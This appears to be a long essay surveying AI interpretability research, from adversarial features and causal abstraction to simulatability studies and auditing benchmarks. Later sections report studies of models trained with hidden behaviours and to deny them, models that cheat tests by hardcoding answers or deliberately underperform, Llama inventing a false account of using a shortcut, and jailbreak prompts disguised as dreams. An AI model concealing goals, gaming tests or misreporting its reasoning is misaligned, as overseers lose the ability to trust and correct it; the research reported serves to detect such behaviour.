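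An invented feature shows how Filan could be right. It is computed from a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. If a chessboard were laid over the image with one pixel per square, the feature would be the total brightness of the white squares minus the total brightness of the black squares. An attacker who raises every pixel on a white square by 1 and lowers every other pixel by 1 raises the feature by 1,024, about as much as changing four pixels on white squares from completely dark to completely bright. Nobody would see the attacker's change, because each pixel moves by less than half a percent of the range, but the rule for computing the feature is easy to understand.

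Real features may have no such simple rule. If a feature gives each of the 1,024 pixels its own unrelated weight, its shortest exact description may be the list of weights, which nobody could learn as a concept. Filan's reply works only for features that someone can compress into a short rule, and the 2019 experiment doesn't show how common those are.

Casper's concession also brings his view closer to the translation definition, which includes concepts a person can learn. If researchers learned to think in terms of adversarial changes, a description in those terms would be a translation, even though an outsider couldn't follow it.

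Engineers can also change the model so that it relies less on features people can't recognise. In adversarial training, they attack a classifier while it is learning and train it to give the right answer anyway. Ilyas and colleagues think models will be both robust and interpretable only if engineers build human assumptions into training through methods like this. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training raised accuracy from 0.7% to 61.6% under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the range, but lowered accuracy on normal images from 94.1% to 87.8%.

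Some companies might accept a loss of six percentage points in accuracy for a classifier they can understand. But the retrained classifier is a different model, so an explanation of it doesn't explain the more accurate classifier a company may already be using.

### Inventing words for machine concepts

TCAV, the method that Been Kim helped develop in 2018, can test only concepts that a user already has. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, colleagues at Google DeepMind, argue that people need new concepts. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts belong only to people, some belong only to machines, and even those that appear shared probably differ on closer inspection.

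Hewitt and colleagues give the "sentiment neuron" as an example of an apparently shared concept. It was an activation in an OpenAI language model that predicted fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name makes it easy for researchers to assume that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name to remind researchers that the machine's concept only overlaps with the human one, and that they still have to find out where the two differ.

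They concede that existing words might describe any machine concept if the description could be long enough. But long descriptions are hard to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". A good word also has a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little.

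Hewitt and colleagues describe interpretability as communication in both directions, in which people learn machine concepts and also teach machines human ones. This goes further than the position paper on two-way communication mentioned earlier, which emphasised that the person receiving an explanation has to understand it.

They tried the idea on Gemma, a Google language model. A language model represents each word or part of a word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word to the vocabulary, put it in many prompts, and paired each prompt with a response they wanted and one they didn't. Training then adjusted the new word's numbers until the wanted responses became more likely. Nothing else in the model changed, so Gemma behaved exactly as before whenever a prompt didn't contain the word.

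They trained three such words:

- **Length.** The researchers asked for responses of a certain length, for example between 600 and 1,000 words. In their tests the ordinary model never complied. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with the new word, many more responses had the right length.
- **Diversity.** Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. A player who guessed at random would have a 69% chance of hitting the right number within ten guesses, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it a chance of only about 20%. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses were much more varied.
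- **Quality.** Gemma scored its own responses to a set of instructions, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. They then asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this new sense, or "extremely not" good. Gemma gave the first group an average score of 3.8 and the second 3.2.

The words for length and diversity are used to teach the model concepts people already understand. The objection is about teaching people the model's concepts. Only the word for quality could do that, and the evidence that it does is thin. When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often the responses it scored lowest. The good responses used rich, effusive language. These findings are informative about Gemma, but people can understand them without learning a new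 concept, because "effusive" and "refusal" are ordinary English words.

A new word can also be useful to people who don't understand it. An engineer might learn that a made-up word improves a model's answers without learning what the better answers have in common. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it, but they count a word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful, for example to control the model. The engineer's word meets that standard even though it doesn't translate the model's concept into one the engineer understands. The standard is therefore closer to Casper's broad definition than to the translation definition.

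Hewitt and colleagues reject the view, held by some researchers, that the ideal is to do without such words and describe a network's mechanisms exactly, with as little abstraction as possible. They object that it isn't clear which level would be exact enough, since someone could describe the layers, the circuits, the code or the atoms in the computer chip. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone wasn't enough to understand the worm.

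There is a good argument for the view that Hewitt and colleagues reject, because studying a network's mathematics without deciding in advance which concepts it must contain is a sensible way to discover what it does. The researchers who studied the network that does clock arithmetic found that it represents numbers as waves. They would probably have missed this if they had looked only for concepts that people use when adding hours, such as counting on from nine. But they still had to explain the mechanism in terms other people could follow. The objection by Hewitt and colleagues applies to researchers who stop before that step.

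### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered the game by playing against itself, without learning from human games, so it had no particular reason to develop human ideas about chess. Because it plays better than any person, some of its ideas may be worth learning.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero. They then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn each concept from chess positions that illustrated it. According to Hewitt and colleagues, all four had won world championship titles, and the researchers wanted players of this standard because they were the most likely to understand AlphaZero's ideas. All four got better at solving the positions. The researchers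 conclude that AlphaZero may have chess knowledge that people don't yet have but could understand.

This counters the objection that people can't understand anything they have no concept for, and the view that human concepts are a fixed list. But only four people took part, and they were among the best in the world at the task, so an ordinary club player may still be unable to learn a concept that a world champion can.

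The researchers also looked specifically for concepts that were both new and teachable, which was reasonable because they wanted to find out whether any existed. The grandmasters' success therefore doesn't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The concepts the researchers passed over may include some that nobody could be taught, and the objection is about those.

It is also hard to tell what the grandmasters learned. A player who studies a set of positions and then finds better moves in similar ones has learned something useful, but it may be a simpler rule that recommends the same moves as AlphaZero's concept in most of the test positions. To find out, researchers would need positions where the rule and the concept lead to different moves.

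### Whether there is only one correct translation

Long before AlphaZero, the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine illustrated this problem by imagining a linguist who meets a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language. The speaker points to a rabbit and says "gavagai". The linguist might translate the word as "rabbit", but it could also mean the rabbit's ears, its whiskers, or a rabbit in a certain position. Philosophers call this the inscrutability of reference.

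*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) applies the argument mainly to the machine, putting it in the linguist's position. An image classifier receives photographs labelled "wolf" and has to infer what the label refers to. In one well-known case, all the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow, and the classifier learned to use snow as the sign of a wolf. In another, a program that generated pictures of dumbbells added a human arm, because an arm was holding the dumbbell in all its training photographs.

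Researchers who study the classifier face the linguist's problem too. If an activation is high for every photograph of a wolf, they might label it "wolf" when it responds to the snow in those photographs. They can easily resolve this ambiguity by testing a photograph of a wolf on grass and another of snow without a wolf. They can also change the activation and see how the classifier's output changes, which Quine's linguist can't do with a speaker's brain.

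Demichelis doesn't think better tests will fully remove the ambiguity. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that words get their meaning from how people use them, and that no rule fully determines how to apply a word, because the rule would need another rule to interpret it. Engineers turned to neural networks because they couldn't write rules for recognising a cat. Demichelis infers that looking for such rules inside the network makes little sense. He therefore expects interpretations to be useful but always partial, and he thinks people can learn more from a model's results than from its mechanisms.

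His argument is persuasive against the hope of a complete and unambiguous explanation of a large network, but it doesn't make all interpretations equally good. "Wolf" and "snow" are both imperfect labels for the activation, but only "snow" leads people to expect the classifier's mistake on an empty snowfield.

A more technical version of the problem remains even when researchers can change the network's internals as they like. Causal abstraction tests an account of a network by swapping activations between inputs, which requires a mapping from activations to the variables in the account. If researchers may choose any mapping, very different accounts can pass the same tests.

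A small hypothetical network receives two numbers, x and y, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Its middle layer has two activations, which copy x and y, and the later layers compare them. Two researchers agree that the middle layer stores y, but one claims that it also stores x, while the other claims that it has already computed whether x and y differ. The table shows how each researcher reads the middle layer's four possible states.

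| Activations in the middle layer | First researcher's reading: x | Second researcher's reading: do x and y differ? | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each researcher now runs the network on (0, 1) and replaces the stored variable with its value from (1, 0), leaving y at 1. The first researcher's variable is x, which changes from 0 to 1. She sets the activations to (1, 1), the state for x = 1 and y = 1, and the network outputs 0, as her account predicts when x and y are the same. The second researcher's variable records whether x and y differ, so it is 1 for both inputs. He leaves the activations at (0, 1), and the network outputs 1, as his account predicts.

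The same thing happens for all sixteen combinations of inputs, so both accounts pass every test, although the second is wrong about the middle layer, which hasn't compared anything. The comparison happens in the second researcher's mapping, when it assigns a meaning to each state. With a large enough table of this kind, someone could match a network to almost any account that gives the same outputs, as long as the activations contain enough information.

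Researchers usually respond by allowing only simple mappings. For example, they may require each variable to correspond to a single activation or to a weighted sum of activations, which amounts to a direction in the model's activations. The first account meets this requirement because x is the first activation. The second does not, because no weighted sum can be higher for both (0, 1) and (1, 0) than for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each pair averages to (½, ½), so any weighted sum has the same average over both pairs.

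This restriction assumes that networks store information in a simple way, so a researcher who relies on it will miss anything stored differently. In the clock-arithmetic network, the hours lie around a circle. No single direction puts all twelve in order, so someone who searched for one would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the hour. Allowing two directions solves the problem in this case, but the more complicated the mappings researchers allow, the more easily a false account can pass.

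Researchers can test a mapping from a model's states to human concepts on inputs they didn't use to construct it. A table that only lists the meanings of known states would fail this test because it doesn't cover new ones. Researchers can also try the same kind of mapping on a network with random weights. If it fits that network just as well, the fit comes from the mapping rather than from anything the trained model learned. Neither check proves that a translation is the only correct one, so researchers who report that a model represents some concept should also report which mappings they allowed.

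## Whether prediction needs understanding, and whether understanding gives prediction

Researchers can check an account of a network by using it to predict what the network will do with new inputs. But people can predict a system's behavior well without any account of how it works. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

### Hempel's thesis and the barometer

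In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. In both, someone derives an event from general laws and particular facts. An astronomer who knows the laws of motion and the positions of the Sun, Moon and Earth can derive an eclipse. The derivation is a prediction if the astronomer makes it before the eclipse and an explanation if she makes it afterward.

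The thesis implies that any good prediction could serve as an explanation. The barometer is a counterexample, and so is a flagpole. If the sun is 45° above the horizon and the pole's shadow is 10 metres long, the pole must be 10 metres high, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height.

The thesis also implies that any good explanation could have served as a prediction. Hempel later defended this claim more firmly, but it has counterexamples too. Michael Scriven's is paresis, a late form of syphilis that affects the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by the earlier infection. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so the doctor couldn't have predicted it. Hempel replied that the explanation is incomplete until we know what distinguishes the patients who develop paresis.

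Supporters of the broad definition of interpretability can use the barometer to argue that prediction is valuable on its own. A ship's captain who sees the reading fall can head for port without knowing any meteorology.

Supporters of the narrower definitions can point out that the captain doesn't know what a barometer measures. If someone carries the barometer up a mountain, the reading falls although no storm is coming. Anyone who knows that it measures air pressure, which is lower at altitude, will expect this, but someone who knows only that low readings come before storms will prepare for a storm and might even hope to prevent it by holding the needle up.

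This is a good argument for understanding, but the person who understands barometers is better off largely because she can better predict what a barometer will do on a mountain or when someone tampers with the needle. Supporters of the broad definition can accept the argument and treat understanding as one way to predict more. The remaining disagreement is partly about which predictions matter. A test score may be enough to predict how a model will do on familiar inputs, but predicting how it will respond to unfamiliar inputs or changes to its internals may require more.

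The paresis example shows that an explanation does not automatically give predictions. Similarly, researchers might trace a model's mistake to a particular circuit and still not know which other inputs will cause the same mistake.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

If explanations help people understand a model, they should also help people predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this more carefully than earlier researchers had. In some previous studies, participants saw an explanation of the same output they had to predict, and the explanation often revealed that output. Participants could also do well by solving the task themselves, since most models are usually right.

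Hase and Bansal tested how well 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics could predict a model's outputs. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the main version of the test, each student studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. The researchers balanced the inputs so that students couldn't succeed by giving the correct label for each input. In another version, students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of that input.

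The study compared five types of explanation. LIME estimates how much each word or fact contributed to the output, and Anchor gives rules that almost always lead to the same output. The other three showed a typical case similar to the one being explained, a series of edits that would change the output, or a combination of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Its last two columns regroup the responses from the first two by type of test.

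| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Typical cases | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits that change the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

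Only two of the twenty changes, LIME on income records and typical cases on altered inputs, were statistically significant. About one change in twenty would pass this test by luck even if no explanation had any effect, so this is weak evidence that the explanations worked. The margins of error ranged from about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement and isn't good evidence that the explanations failed.

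The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't appear to predict how much an explanation helped with altered inputs. They rated the combination among the best, although it didn't clearly improve their predictions. This supports the Alignment Forum researchers' worry that people can feel they understand a model when they don't.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study that gave participants more opportunity to learn by letting them edit examples during training and see how the model's output and its explanation changed. They still predicted the model's output only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't improve their accuracy. This was true even of a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, a type that many researchers consider interpretable without further explanation.

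A model's size also affects how well people can predict its outputs, as Lipton had suggested. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 participants to work out the outputs of supposedly interpretable models, and to say how the outputs would change if the inputs changed slightly. Participants became less accurate as the number of arithmetic operations increased.

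The explanations may still have been useful, because people want them for other reasons too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) treats interpretability as something researchers can't measure directly, and proposes measuring three of its possible effects: whether people can predict what the model will do, whether they follow its advice, and whether they notice its errors. An explanation might help with one of these and not the others.

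### Whether language models' own explanations help

A language model's explanation of its own answer may sound convincing whether or not it matches how the model produced the answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposes a test in which a person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer altered versions of the question. The person may decline to guess if the explanation gives no clue.

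Suppose a model answers that a granite pebble will sink in water, and explains that stones are denser than water. A person would infer that the model will also answer that marble and pumice sink. If it answers that marble sinks and pumice floats, one of the two inferences is wrong, so the explanation isn't very precise, in the paper's terms. An explanation should also be general, meaning it should let people infer the model's answers to a range of other questions. "This pebble is denser than water" is less general because it doesn't help people infer the answers about marble or pumice.

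The test measures whether an explanation is true of the model, not of the world. If the model wrongly answered that pumice sinks, the explanation about stones would be false but would correctly predict the model's answer.

A person might have guessed the model's answers without reading the explanation, so later researchers added a comparison. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a predictor P that first sees the original question x, the model's answer y and the altered question x′, and then makes a second prediction with the explanation e:

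first prediction = P(x, y, x′), second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′).

Only an improvement from the first phase to the second counts as evidence for the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-phase design with both people and language models as predictors. *ConSim* (2025) tests concept-based explanations with a language model in place of a person. The language model receives a description of the task and examples of the other model's outputs, then predicts that model's outputs on new examples.

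Replacing people with language models makes these studies much cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that a capable language model can bypass the explanation by answering the altered question itself. Its answer will often match that of the model under study. If it predicts 85% of answers correctly without an explanation and 87% with one, the 87% mostly reflects its own ability. The same paper mentions a 2025 extension of the test to tasks in which a model writes longer text, where explanations helped more on tasks that depended on skill than on those that depended on knowledge. This makes sense because a method for solving a problem applies to similar problems, while an explanation of one fact seldom reveals which other facts a model knows.

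### Predicting unfamiliar inputs from attention patterns

In these experiments, explanations often failed to improve predictions, but most of the explanations came from outside the model or from the model's own account of itself. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* whether researchers could predict what a model would do with unfamiliar inputs by looking inside it while it processed familiar ones.

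They trained 270 small language-model-style networks to classify strings of brackets. A string such as "(())" was correct and one such as "((()" was incorrect. A network could get every training example right by either of two rules:

- **Counting.** The string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting.** The numbers are equal, and at no point have more brackets closed than opened.

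The rules disagree about "))((", which has two of each bracket in the wrong order. The training data contained no strings of this type. Every network classified familiar strings with at least 99% accuracy, so an ordinary test couldn't show which rule it had learned. When the researchers tried the unfamiliar strings, 66 networks accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to the nesting rule's requirement to reject them all, and the rest were in between.

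The researchers then looked at the networks' attention heads, using only familiar strings. At the end of a string, a head assigns a weight to each earlier bracket. In some networks, a head's weights separated the positions where more brackets had closed than opened from the other positions. The nesting rule depends on this information, so Li and colleagues predicted that a network with such a head would follow the rule.

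Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as predicted. But the prediction was incomplete, because the researchers found the head in only 68% of the networks that rejected most of these strings. Other work has shown that a network can check nesting while spreading its attention almost evenly, which may explain how some of the remaining 32% did it.

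Li and colleagues also compared this method with one that used only the number of layers, the number of heads and weight decay, a training setting that discourages large weights. This second method used no information from inside the network. The table gives the probability that each method would rank a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, where 0.5 is chance.

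| Basis for the prediction | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside the networks predicted less well than using their training settings when the researchers had already seen networks with the same settings, and better when they hadn't. Training settings and barometers share a weakness, because both predict through correlations. A correlation can predict very well until conditions change, and then prediction requires knowing more about the particular system.

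But the head doesn't necessarily make a network follow the nesting rule. The researchers forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier bracket and retested the networks. Networks whose heads had always attended most to the violations became worse at following the rule, as expected. Other networks had heads that attended to violations only if the string had more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attended to the other positions. These networks followed the rule better after the change, so their heads had been interfering with the rule even though they predicted it.

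Li and colleagues defend such predictions by appealing to instrumentalism, the view that science aims to predict what people can observe rather than discover what is really there. They treat the head as a trace of the rule, without claiming that it carries out the rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability would exclude this explanation because it doesn't give the steps from input to output. The explanation is still easy to express in human concepts, so a method can satisfy the translation definition and predict well without finding the mechanism.

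The same approach worked less well on language. The researchers studied 79 networks that turned statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a network should move the main verb's "does" to the front, but one that had learned to move the first auxiliary would start with "Doesn't". Fifty-nine networks had a head that focused on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and 76% of these usually chose the correct word in unfamiliar ones. The reported figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 networks did so, so predicting success for networks with such a head was only about nine percentage points more accurate than predicting it for every network. Disabling the heads made almost no difference.

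The researchers also missed a group of eighteen single-layer networks that followed neither rule on unfamiliar strings and instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. The group was visible only in the networks' behaviour, and Li and colleagues found it by comparing the networks' answers rather than examining their attention.

The experiment also depended on having hundreds of tiny networks and knowing in advance which rules they might learn, whereas a company usually has one large model and doesn't know the possible rules. Causal evidence may sometimes be the better basis for prediction. Li and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which Jing Huang, Potts and colleagues found that features with a causal role in a model predicted its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features without one.

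### Training a system to make the predictions

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained to answer questions about a language model from that model's activations. The researchers who studied brackets chose which attention patterns to look for, whereas training determines what this assistant looks for. OpenAI's researchers scored descriptions of neurons by how well they predicted activations, while this method trains the assistant to predict what the model will say or do.

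The assistant has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder checks the activations for 32,768 possible directions and keeps the 16 strongest at each word or part of a word. The decoder, a language model, receives this list and a question, such as whether the model being studied is using a shortcut. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass on information that is useful for many questions. People can read descriptions of the listed concepts to see what an answer might be based on.

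In the first stage of training, the assistant learns to continue passages from the web, using the activations of a Llama model that has processed the preceding text. It is trained to predict the passage's real continuation, not the one Llama would generate. In the second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about a user, such as whether the user has a job.

Huang and colleagues tested the assistant on prompts that tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions. When a prompt disguised the request as part of a dream, the assistant identified the harmful action about 50% of the time. Asking Llama directly, or using a similar decoder trained without the short list, did so less than 30% of the time. In another test, Llama received a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a hard question about prime numbers. When asked whether it had used a shortcut,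 Llama tended to make up a clever mathematical trick, while the decoders were much more likely to mention the shortcut it had been given. However, the activations came from the message that contained the shortcut, so the decoders may have detected only that a shortcut was available, not that Llama would use it.

The short list sometimes made the predictions worse. On one type of trick prompt, the assistant's success rate more than tripled when the researchers removed the list and gave the decoder all the activations. In such cases, the version without the list is better for anyone who wants only predictions, and it would fully satisfy the broad definition. Under the translation definition, the version with the list is the better interpretation even when it predicts less well, because a person can inspect the list.

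The concepts in the list can also be hard to interpret. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the strongest concepts included legal contexts and responsibility. Huang and colleagues take this as support for the decoder's answer. But the same description also includes full stops, so punctuation may partly explain why the concept was active.

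Better evidence exists for the decoder's account of an arithmetic mistake. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. This suggests that Llama treats the numbers as dates, since 9/11 comes after 9/9 on a calendar. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, so an experiment on the model's internals also supports this interpretation.

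*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay about this work, presents it as a compromise between Google DeepMind's pragmatic research and attempts to understand networks completely. An assistant that predicted a model well enough would have to learn a great deal about the model's internal structure, and people could then extract what they needed. The essay also suggests rewarding the assistant when its answers help a person, or a language model standing in for one, to predict the model. This would train the assistant to inform people as well as predict. But a language model standing in for a person could bypass the assistant's explanations, as it can in tests of simulatability.

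### Predicting a model from its behaviour alone

A method that never looks inside a model may predict what it will do just as well as one that does. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that predicts a model's success on individual tasks from its record on past tasks. A language model first rates every task from 0 to 5 on each of 18 scales, according to how demanding the task is on that scale. *Scales++* (2025) uses most of the same scales, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science.

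The method in *General Scales* trains a separate program on ratings of what tasks demand, such as logical reasoning, to predict whether a model will succeed at a task it hasn't tried. Suppose a model usually solves problems rated 3 for logical reasoning but fails those rated 5. It will probably fail a new problem rated 5 for logical reasoning and 1 for everything else, and the logical reasoning required is probably the reason. *General Scales* reports that the program's predictions are good even for new types of task.

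This counts against the view that readable explanations must come from a model's internals. The scales are human concepts, and they predict a failure and suggest a reason for it. An engineer who wants to know which tasks a model can handle may therefore not need to examine its activations.

The method is much less suited to problems unrelated to task difficulty, such as a model that writes insecure code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Researchers comparing ways to find such problems usually plant them so that they know the right answer.

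### Finding planted behaviours

Casper, who claimed that interpretability tools are interchangeable with other ways of debugging models, co-wrote one of the earliest large comparisons of this kind. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 Trojans in an image classifier. A smiley-face sticker made the classifier label any image a bullfrog, and it labeled any picture that happened to contain a fork a cicada. Others responded to a texture across the whole image, such as jaguar fur.

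The researchers first tested 16 methods that highlight which parts of an image influence a classifier. They gave these methods images that contained a trigger, an advantage that an engineer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have. Even so, most struggled to beat a simple program that highlights edges.

They then tested nine methods that create images from scratch to make the model give a chosen wrong label. One thousand people used these images to try to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people succeed more than half the time on average, and none worked for textures. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) gives the earlier success rate as 49% and describes a later entry that set a new record.

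The results support Casper's advice to judge tools by the same standard, whatever field they come from, since the most successful methods came from research on attacking classifiers. Creating images for individual neurons inside the network helped less than creating images for its final output. The tools varied widely in how well they worked, and different tools found different Trojans, which is a reason to use several together. Casper and colleagues also caution that planted Trojans create unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

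Later researchers hid behaviours in language models and asked investigators to find them. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams, working with auditing tools, found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded. The number of successful teams doesn't show how much any one tool helped, because the teams may also have differed in skill. The organisers couldn't repeat the exercise with the same people, who now knew the answer.

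In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the test many times. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then had up to ten guesses at the behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Each tool was tested in 16 runs per model, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

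| Tool the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Choosing the opening words of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

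The three best tools don't use the model's internals. For each, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. A large part of the benefit therefore came from the second model's prompts.

Five tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Most of these tools examined activations from 50 general prompts, which may not bring out a behaviour that appears only in particular situations.

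Two cases show how far the tools can replace one another. Some models were sceptical of proposed laws on AI. The investigator found this in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 with either of two prompting tools. The last three tools worked about equally well. Another group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. No tool based on internals helped the investigator find this. But when the investigator had the models write the user's messages, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator got the right answer in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

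Access to a model's internals may be essential for other problems. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which teams without that access couldn't identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The evidence supports a weaker version of Casper's claim, that different tools can often be used for the same task, but not his literal claim.

The experiment also included a case where understandable information didn't lead to a correct prediction. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests checked for. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was an important clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never discovered the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that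 finding relevant evidence is easier than thinking of the right hypothesis. A more capable investigator might have done better, and this benchmark can't show whether a failure comes from a poor tool or from an investigator that uses it poorly.

The planted behaviours may also be unrealistically easy to find by examining the model's internals. The narrow training used to plant them changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a behaviour that develops throughout ordinary training could be spread more widely.

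### Prediction as a test of interpretation

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) require interpretations to be predictive without defining interpretability as prediction. They say interpretability aims to explain how a model's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour, but argue that researchers should trust an interpretation only if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

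Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require falsifiability, but they add two new requirements, that claims be reproducible and predictive. A reproducible claim holds in repeated studies and on other types of data. Sparse autoencoders often fail this requirement. For example, a refusal feature found in chat conversations didn't carry over to web text. Researchers can use a predictive claim to determine what the model will do in conditions they haven't tested.

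Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model chooses the masculine "El doctor". Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and researchers can't tell which from sentences like those in the training data. If it responds to doctors, the model is probably biased. If it responds to men, it may just be expressing a gender that the text has already given. The two interpretations lead to different predictions about a sentence that clearly refers to a female doctor, so researchers can use such a sentence to test them.

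They distinguish this from what machine-learning researchers usually call prediction, which is just a model's output. In science, a prediction is a consequence of a hypothesis, and if it turns out to be false, researchers have to reconsider the hypothesis. The hospital's program for predicting a classifier's mistakes makes many predictions, but none of them tests a hypothesis about how the classifier works. Under Casper's definition the program is an interpretability tool, but for Lee and colleagues its accuracy alone wouldn't make it an interpretation. An untested account of a circuit would be an interpretation, but researchers shouldn't yet rely on it.

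The researchers rate four families of current methods and find that none meets all three requirements of the standard. Simple classifiers trained on activations do best on reproducibility, and models built around concepts chosen by experts do best on falsifiability. Analyses of attention fail all three. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the one on attention is too harsh. Li and colleagues used attention patterns to predict how networks would treat unfamiliar strings of brackets, and their prediction could easily have proved false.

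## Whether inferring a model's bias from its training data counts

A person can make a testable prediction about a model without running it. Casper gives an example in *EIS II*: "The dataset has this particular bias, so the model probably will as well." This is dataset-to-model inference, which means predicting a property of a trained model from a property of its training data. It counts as interpretability under the broad definition but not under the model-internal one. Whether it counts under the translation definition is less clear, because the claim uses human concepts but nobody has checked whether the model uses them.

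### Reasons for and against

People can sometimes use a model's training data to make specific predictions about its mistakes. In Casper's parable, Bob saw that the training images included few Black people, so he could have expected mistakes on photographs of Black people before anyone reported one. He couldn't have learned from a test score alone which photographs the model would get wrong.

Anyone who has the training data can also make this inference with little effort, although outside auditors often don't have it. Reading a sample of the data requires no knowledge of neural networks, and an engineer can do it before paying for a training run. Someone who finds a flaw this way also has a good idea of what to change.

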